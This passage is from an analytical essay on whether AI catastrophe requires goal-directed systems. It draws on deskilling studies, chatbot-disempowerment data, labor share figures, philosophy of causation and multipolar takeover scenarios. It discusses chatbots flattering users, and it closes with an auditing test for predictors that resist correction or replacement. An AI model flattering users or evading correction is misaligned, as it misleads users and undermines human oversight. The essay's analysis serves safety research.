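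The clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that fatigue or haste alone might have led doctors to find fewer adenomas. Even with the tool on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it, though the difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload would explain both falls, but so would a loss of skill that the tool only partly made up for.

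The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women in the study, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. The two clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a few unusually good months are followed by more ordinary ones.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with a reliable tool may pay less attention to spotting growths and more to other parts of the examination, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals do not preserve the skills that doctors need when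 the tool fails. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study only to generate hypotheses.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with a similar AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the tool. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

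Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some loss.

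Other studies are more encouraging. According to Pedersen and colleagues, a study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline in the three years after they began using AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes that study as reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later examinations, though it included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

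The Polish study makes it plausible that a human check can weaken within months, even among specialists. It provides little evidence about catastrophe, because the doctors could still do the job and the Norwegian results suggest they might recover quickly.

### People who are still learning

Someone who uses AI from the start might never acquire a skill. To test this, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave randomly chosen participants an AI assistant for 11 fraction problems, then removed it without warning for three more. Participants who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for those who never had it.

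The difference was largest among people who had asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. This comparison is weaker evidence because participants chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for hints may be more interested in learning.

The session lasted about 15 minutes, and participants did the final problems right after losing the AI, so the result could reflect annoyance or a lack of warm-up as well as lost learning. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates two effects. The first is how much worse people do at the moment they lose a tool, which mostly measures how useful the tool was. The second, the only one that can reveal a lasting effect on skill, is how well they do later on new problems compared with people who practised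 differently.

Trattner's review of the evidence includes a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework marks rose but their closed-book exam marks fell. The researchers did not assign students to use AI, so the result depends on assumptions about how those students would have done without it.

The tool's design seems to matter a great deal. In one experiment, unrestricted AI help made high-school students perform worse in mathematics once they no longer had it, but an AI tutor designed to guide them largely avoided this harm. In another, AI helped people make decisions while they had it, with no detectable change in their skill afterwards. A third found that people chose exercises better on their own after the AI had contrasted its recommendation with an alternative than after it had given a one-sided explanation. Explanations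 can therefore help people learn, but the medical experiments showed that they can also make people trust a wrong answer.

### What people hand over to chatbots

People who let an AI system decide what they believe or do can lose influence over their own lives without losing any skill. *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

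The study counts people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Researchers usually cannot tell what somebody's values are from a conversation, so they mostly measured the *potential* for these harms. A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. For value judgements, severe potential meant that the user systematically left moral questions to the chatbot, and for actions, that the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

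Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in about one in 2,100, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in about one in 5,600. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that the chatbot had written, then regretted it. If people had 100 million chatbot conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases daily.

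These rates are uncertain because another AI model rated the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, so it could often have rated a moderate case as severe. If 1% of conversations were moderate and the model wrongly rated one in 20 of those as severe, these mistakes would account for most of a severe rate of 0.076%. The study may also have missed actual harm, because it could detect it only if users mentioned it in the same conversation, and many people who regret taking advice never go back to say so.

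Moderate or severe potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). It also seemed to increase between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated, though the kinds of people giving ratings may have changed.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more highly than average, so a company that trains a chatbot on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. Bengio's rule against selecting a predictor for the effects of its answers would forbid such training, so some of what the study found, especially flattery, might not occur with a goal-free system. But many users were asking to be told what to do, and some people would probably treat a predictor's probabilities as instructions too.

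Most of the harms in the study were private, and people were influenced in different directions. Leaving a partner or cancelling a subscription, for example, didn't affect who governed the country. People could collectively lose control through a much smaller influence that pushed everyone the same way. If 30% of voters asked a chatbot about a referendum and it persuaded one in 20 of them to switch to the same side, the margin would change by three percentage points. None of those conversations would need to look severe, so a count of severe cases could miss the change.

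### Workers' share of income

Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will make institutions less dependent on people's work. If this were already happening, one might expect workers to receive a smaller share of national income. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing goods and services. The Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

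This figure is not comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues describe as stable for over a century, because the two measures count different things as income from work. In a separate Bureau of Labor Statistics series covering nonfarm businesses, the share was 53.0% in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses the bureau's figures to show that the labor share stayed near 63% for much of the late twentieth century and began a long decline in the early 2000s. As of June 2026, it was only 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level, so most of the decline happened before chatbots were available. Economists have proposed several causes, including older technologies, the growth of a few very successful companies, and companies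 raising prices further above their costs. S&P Global (2026) adds globalisation and describes the causes as uncertain and probably multiple.

The recent fall in workers' share also looks much like those after earlier recessions, when companies' output and prices recovered faster than wages. It happened within industries, not through a shift towards industries that employ fewer people. The headline of an article by Roytburg (2026), *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, describes the share as being at a record low "before the AI boom even begins". AI could still have caused some of the latest decline. It might also reduce the share without replacing anyone, if the profits of chip makers and data centres grew faster than wages.

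Workers can earn more even as their share of national income falls. If they start with half of a country's income, and total income then grows by 10% while their pay grows by 5%, their share falls to about 48%. The share is also a poor measure of their bargaining power. Dockworkers receive a tiny part of national income, but their strikes can stop most of a country's trade. If strikes stopped causing disruption because software kept the work going, that would be better evidence that AI was weakening workers' influence.

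Still, the long decline is a reason to worry about whether people would recover lost influence. Before 2000, workers' share usually rose again later in an economic expansion, but after the two recessions of the 2000s it recovered little, even though no machine was resisting a recovery.

### Could institutions manage without the models?

There is much less evidence that governments, courts or armed forces already depend on AI outputs they cannot check or replace. *Who's in Charge?* mentions that some British members of parliament appear to use chatbots to help write speeches. This is a convenience, since they could still write speeches without chatbots. The Polish clinics also kept working on days when the AI was off, although they found fewer adenomas.

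Banks that relied on credit ratings before 2008 could have replaced them only by hiring analysts to examine thousands of mortgages, which nobody could do in the week that prices collapsed. An institution that relied on an AI model in the same way could look well run until the model failed.

Ordinary performance figures would not show how well people can work without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) studied people solving logic puzzles and found that their results with AI overestimated how well they later did alone. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Similarly, a tax office could report that its staff caught 95% of errors even if they would catch only 60% without their AI software.

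Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice without it. A court or a ministry could do the same. A benefits office could have staff decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's recommendation. If they took twice as long but made equally good decisions, the model would be saving time. If they could not decide the claims at all, the office would learn this before a cyberattack disabled the model. Armed forces probably run exercises of this kind, but they have good reasons to keep the results secret, so the lack of published evidence of a problem is not very reassuring.

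### How hard it would be to go back

Reliance on a tool becomes dependence when people can no longer take over the task again soon enough, or when nobody would try. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. The study does not count this as disempowerment, because the sailors still know where they are and can go where they want. The lost skill would matter if a war destroyed the satellites, and recovering it would then depend on how many people could still teach it.

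Suppose a country has 100 doctors who can find adenomas without AI. Four of them retire each year, and all their replacements learn only with AI. After ten years, 60 of the original doctors remain, and if each can train two colleagues a year, they could teach the 40 replacements within a year. After 24 years, only four remain. If newly trained doctors can also teach, it would take about three years to get back to 100 doctors with the skill. Until those last four retire a year later, the loss is slow to reverse, but reversing it is quite possible. After that, the country would have to rebuild the skill from textbooks and recordings.

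Studies lasting three months, or even three years, cannot detect this kind of loss, because most of the doctors in them learned their skills before AI arrived. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the loss could begin even before AI takes over a task, through what they call anticipatory disinvestment. If people expect AI to do a job soon, students have less reason to train for it and employers have less reason to teach it.

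The motive to reverse these changes also varies. Clinics count how many adenomas their doctors find, and missed adenomas can become cancers, so a fall in skill is likely to alarm somebody. People who let a chatbot run their relationships could stop at any time, but many like the advice, and most of those who had adopted a false belief during the conversations still held it when the conversations ended. The people who lose economic influence are often not the ones who could restore it. A worker may want more bargaining power, but the employer who would have to grant it saves money by refusing.

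The response to the Polish study gives some support to Jedlička's objection that gradual scenarios leave out how people react to losses. Within months of the study, doctors were proposing regular practice without AI. Such practice costs little compared with rebuilding a lost skill. If the country in the example kept just ten doctors in practice without AI and replaced them as they retired, it could have 90 doctors with the skill after two years and all 100 early in the third. But somebody would have to pay for those ten during the many years when the AI worked well and they seemed unnecessary.

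## Does the claim become trivial once human and institutional goals count?

None of the four routes to catastrophe requires an AI system with goals, but all of them involve people who want something. The seed agencies in the wheat example want bigger harvests, the attacker wants victims, the property developer wants her hotel, and the insurance company wants to keep its customers. Someone who believes that catastrophe requires goals can therefore reply that the people involved had goals, even though the AI system did not.

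### What this reply costs

The reply replaces reading A with reading C, under which the necessary goals can belong to anyone. That makes the claim very hard to refute, but only because it covers nearly every man-made disaster. From the 1920s, companies added lead to petrol because they wanted to stop engines knocking, and the fumes harmed children's brains for decades. The Newfoundland fleet overfished because it wanted fish. On reading C, both cases support the claim just as much as any AI catastrophe would.

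Suppose one laboratory trains an agent to raise a company's share price, another builds a predictor from a fixed archive, and a regulator can inspect only one of the two systems. Readings A and B give her a reason to inspect the agent, but reading C gives her no reason to prefer either, because both laboratories have owners with goals. The claim began as advice about how to build AI, and under reading C it no longer helps with that decision.

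In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher Mackie (1965) explained that people who ask for a cause are looking for a difference within some range of cases, which he called the causal field. A factor present in every case cannot explain that difference. If a doctor asks why a man has skin cancer now and did not have it before, the answer might be a dose of radiation. If she asks why he has it when other men who received the same dose do not, the answer cannot be radiation. Similarly, somebody wants something from every AI system in use, including those that never hurt anyone, so human goals cannot explain why one system led to disaster and another did not. They make a difference only in a wider field, such as all the disasters in Earth's history, where they separate wars from asteroid strikes.

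### How close the goal must be to the harm

Reading C could be true but uninformative. Whether it is true depends on how closely the goal has to be connected to the harm.

Some of Aum Shinrikyo's leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse, so the harm itself was their goal. The organisers of Castle Bravo wanted to test a bomb, and contaminating inhabited islands was a side effect. The connection between goal and harm is looser still in a bank run. Each depositor wants only their own savings, and one withdrawal does no damage. The bank fails because thousands of people withdraw at once, though none of them wanted it to fail.

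If reading C requires a goal to cause the harm, it is false. A failed wheat harvest that starved tens of millions of people would be a catastrophe that nobody intended.

If side effects count, reading C covers many more cases. If 1,000 companies each ran an AI system with a 0.01% chance a year of setting off a catastrophe, few managers would think their own company reckless, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year would be about 9.5%. Reading C would cover such a catastrophe because the pursuit of profit would have caused it.

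To include something like a bank run, the defender has to loosen the connection further and say only that nobody would have queued at the bank without wanting something. Reading C is then true of every AI catastrophe, because people build AI systems for a reason, but it is equally true of every catastrophe that involves a dam, because people build dams for a reason too.

### Companies, states and markets

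The defender could try to strengthen the connection again by attributing the goal to a group. Perhaps a company wanted the outcome even though no individual in it did. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups really are agents, with their own beliefs and desires and a capacity to act on them. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, explains that their argument rests on a problem with voting.

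Suppose three directors agree that their company should release a forecasting tool if it is both accurate and secure, and otherwise keep it back.

| Director | Is it accurate? | Is it secure? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each director's are consistent. If the board votes on accuracy and security and then applies its rule, it releases a tool that two of the three directors want to withhold. If it votes directly on release, it withholds the tool. The company's position therefore depends on its procedure as well as its directors' views, and List and Pettit conclude that the company is forming attitudes of its own.

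Moen accepts that majority views can be inconsistent but thinks individuals still control the result. Ben knows how the board works, so he can pretend to believe the tool is inaccurate. Only Ana then votes that it is accurate, and the board withholds the tool, as Ben wanted. Whoever decides which questions the board votes on has similar power. Because such manipulation is nearly always possible, any explanation of the board's decision has to include what each director wanted, and Moen sees no need to add a company mind. In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) had already objected that believers in group agents overlook the strategic behaviour of the people inside them. Group agency can still be a useful fiction, as when international relations scholars model a country as if it wanted to cut its defence spending.

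Moen's reply works well for three directors who understand one another, but it is less convincing for a ministry of 10,000 people, where nobody may know enough to steer the result. The defender of reading C can accept either view, because under both, somebody close to the decision had a goal. If a company releases a dangerous tool, List and Pettit can point to the company's goals and Moen to the directors'.

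Markets are a harder case for the defender, because even Pettit does not treat every group as an agent. According to Moen, Pettit accepts that people are speaking metaphorically when they ascribe attitudes to the bond market. A market has no board and no procedure for reconciling its members' beliefs, yet it can reliably produce the same outcome almost regardless of who takes part.

The essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep going and he catches up. Different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. The essay then describes a scenario in which companies adopt software to manage their staff because those that refuse fall behind. These companies increasingly trade with one another, and regulators lose track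 of what they are doing. Eventually their factories use up the farmland and drinking water that people need to survive. In one version managers lose their jobs first and in another engineers do, but the ending is the same because competition keeps rewarding further automation.

The companies in this story end up under the control of AI systems trained to be productive, so it is not an example of catastrophe from goal-free AI. A market of people using tools can be similarly hard to change, though. If an insurer with 2% of the market gives up its claims tool, its prices rise, its customers move to competitors that still have one, and the industry uses the tool about as much as before. Nobody planned this apparent resistance, and a market cannot foresee an attempt to stop it. A law that bans the tool for every insurer at once would probably work, unless particular companies, which can plan,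 lobbied against it.

The essay does not call such processes agents, on the grounds that doing so would probably cause more confusion than it is worth. It offers two compatible explanations of how humanity died out in the story. One is that many agents each contributed to the result, which suggests giving each agent a strong preference for keeping people alive. The other is that competitive pressure gradually excluded people, which suggests reducing the pressure. A regulator who assumed that every catastrophe starts with somebody's goal would probably think of the first remedy and might miss the second.

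Markets also matter to people who worry only about AI systems with goals. Bengio and colleagues warn that competition between laboratories and between countries is selecting for more autonomous and goal-directed AI. Competition can therefore lead developers to build systems with goals, even though it has no goals itself.

### When the person and the tool together form an agent

The defender can argue that when intelligence officers do the planning for an AI system that cannot plan, the officers and the system together have all three features that Carlsmith fears in a power-seeking AI. On this view, human-directed catastrophes confirm that the danger comes from agents. This is a better argument than pointing out that people always want something.

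This fairly describes the officers and their system, as it did the property developer and her predictor. But it undermines the advice that made the claim interesting. If the agent is the person and the machine together, removing the machine's goals does not remove the agent, because the goals came from the person. A defender who counts the pair as an agent can keep the claim true, but cannot then promise that a machine without goals is safe.

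There are three replies to the objection, each meant to show that it matters where the goals are even if the pair is an agent. They concern how people could prevent the harm, how they could detect it and how far it could spread.

The difference is clearest in prevention. Stopping a general from misusing a predictor requires courts, access controls and officers who will refuse his orders, while stopping an AI from developing goals requires better training methods. Neither set of measures, even if perfect, would address the other problem. Some safeguards help with both, such as a rule that three independent officials must approve any large operation.

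The argument about detection is weaker, because whether a human's plan or an AI's is easier to detect depends on the particular people and systems. Investigators know how to look for the orders and budgets that officers leave behind, whereas an AI's plan might exist only as numbers inside a network that nobody can interpret. However, one person with a downloaded model may leave almost no trace, while a company can log every command that its AI agents run.

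When people make the strategic decisions, their attention limits the scale. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes for each decision, so she can make 48 in an eight-hour day. If each hacking operation needs four decisions a day, she can run 12 operations. Running 12,000 would take 1,000 officers, any of whom might talk to a journalist, whereas an AI that made its own plans would need only more computers.

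This limit disappears if the officer lets a program carry out the predictor's highest-scoring actions. She can then start 12,000 operations by choosing a single goal, with no colleagues who could expose her. The three replies therefore preserve a useful distinction while people still make the decisions, but the distinction becomes less useful as those decisions are automated. The difference in prevention lasts longest, because somebody still has to choose the goal, and a court which that person does not control can hold them responsible.

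### Important without being necessary

An AI's goals can matter a great deal without being necessary for catastrophe. Mackie's account of causes explains how, using a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler were sufficient together, and without the short circuit the other two would not have been. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. As a formula,

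the result happens if and only if (A and X) or Y

Here A is the cause in question, X is whatever else A needs to produce the result, and Y is all the other ways of producing it. Neither A nor X is sufficient alone.

For an AI catastrophe, let A be an AI system with hostile goals. X is then what A also needs to cause the catastrophe, which is capability, access to the world and people's failure to stop it in time. Y covers causes that don't require A, and includes a shared error about wheat, a recipe for a deadly virus in the wrong hands, a general using a predictor, and a society that can no longer manage without its tools.

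Reading A amounts to the claim that Y is empty. Mackie contrasts two medical examples. Yellow fever always involves the yellow fever virus, although the virus is not sufficient because some people are immune. Eating sweets causes tooth decay, but people who never eat sweets can get it too. Reading A implies that catastrophic harm always involves goals, as yellow fever always involves the virus. The four routes suggest that goals are more like sweets, in that the harm can occur without them.

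Goals might still matter a great deal even if catastrophe can happen without them, just as tooth decay can occur in people who never eat sweets but might be rare among them. Suppose the chance of catastrophe this century is 6% from hostile AI and 4% from everything else, with no overlap. Removing AI systems' goals would cut the total from 10% to 4%, which would be an enormous achievement. If the figures were 0.1% and 9.9%, removing the goals would hardly help. Removing them could also increase the risk from everything else. If people trusted goal-free systems more and relied on them more heavily, the 4% might rise to 7%, which would halve the benefit. These numbers are all invented, and Mackie's formula cannot provide real ones.

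The formula can also mislead anyone trying to infer causes from patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) explains that theories of causation based on regular patterns lost support after the philosopher David Lewis criticised them in 1973. One problem is that a pattern can exist without causation, as when a cock crows before every sunrise. Suppose hurried companies tend to build autonomous agents and skip safety tests. Accidents would then follow autonomous agents even if the missing tests caused every accident. To find out whether the goals mattered, investigators would have to ask what would have happened if the same company had built a goal-free system.

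### Taking one thing away at a time

The same question applies to each of the four routes. In the table below, the only human goals removed are aims to harm or dominate other people. Removing every human goal would prevent all four harms, but only because nobody would plant wheat or lend money, which would make the claim trivial in the same way as reading C.

| Route | Without AI goals | Without human aims to harm or dominate | Without the AI's capability |
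|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error | Remains | Remains | Remains if people trust a weaker model |
| Hazardous knowledge | Remains | Mostly disappears | Disappears unless there is another source |
| Goals from an operator | Remains | Mostly disappears | Shrinks to what the operator can do unaided |
| Widespread reliance | Remains | Remains, but is easier to reverse | Mostly disappears |

As expected, every harm remains without AI goals, because these are routes that a system without goals could take. A takeover by a hostile AI, by contrast, would disappear without AI goals but remain even if every person were kind. Removing capability does the most good overall, but it also removes the forecasts and medicines that people want from AI. It does not reliably prevent confident errors, since the models behind Castle Bravo and the credit ratings were much less capable than today's AI systems.

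The word "mostly" allows for people who could cause harm without meaning to, such as the inventor in Wentworth's story or the property developer who backs an ally.

A factor can be a cause of a harm even if the harm would have happened without it. Mackie discusses a crime committed by two gang members whose boss would have sent others if they had refused. The two still caused the crime. Similarly, if an attacker uses one open-weight model when another would have worked just as well, removing the first would not have prevented the attack, but its developer cannot say that the model played no part.

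The test is less clear when two sufficient causes act at once, as when two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same moment. Removing either bullet would not save him, and Mackie thinks our ordinary idea of a cause doesn't clearly settle which one killed him. AI models that share errors could create the same problem. If a government trusts two models that both wrongly predict that the new wheat is safe, removing either one might change nothing, although removing both would have saved the harvest.

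### A claim that could turn out to be false

Reading B is the most promising basis for an informative claim about AI design, but it can also become trivial. If an AI counts as resisting only when it acts *in order to* avoid correction, a resistant AI has a goal by definition. The definition of resistance therefore has to depend on what happens when people try to correct the system.

A computer worm that copies itself faster than technicians can delete it would then count as resistant, although it follows one fixed rule, and technicians can defeat it once they understand the rule. Bacteria are harder to defeat, even though they have no goals, because natural selection keeps favouring the ones that survive each new drug. That suggests a more precise claim:

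*An AI system will keep finding new ways round people's attempts to correct it only if something selects its outputs for their effects on the world. That could be its training, a search inside it, competition between versions of it, or a person who uses it.*

The claim is not true by definition, because engineers can examine how a system was selected separately from how it behaves. It also matters for design, because engineers can influence training, internal search and the choice between versions, which Bengio's rule against selecting a predictor for its consequences is meant to address, but they have little influence over the person who uses the system. The claim gives no assurance about harms involving recipes, bad harvests or insurers, because those harms do not require an AI that keeps evading correction.

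To refute the claim, engineers would have to train a predictor without selecting for consequences and find that it still evaded correction with nobody steering it. Suppose auditors prepare 10,000 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair about the danger of replacing this predictor and the other about the danger of replacing a different system in an equivalent situation. If the predictor's errors are independent of each other and unrelated to its survival, it should rate its own replacement as more dangerous in about 5,000 pairs. A result of 5,500 would be ten standard deviations above that.

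That would be alarming but not conclusive, because the predictor could have learned the bias from human writing about AI. The auditors would then have to change their approach, for example by correcting the bias with new data or replacing the predictor in small steps. A bias learned from such writing should not keep reappearing in whatever form defeats the latest correction. If the errors did keep shifting that way, and did so in predictors trained from different random starting points, the claim would be false. Someone could still defend reading B by saying that the predictor must have acquired goals by accident, but engineers would then know that a predictor can acquire goals even when consequences are kept out of its training.
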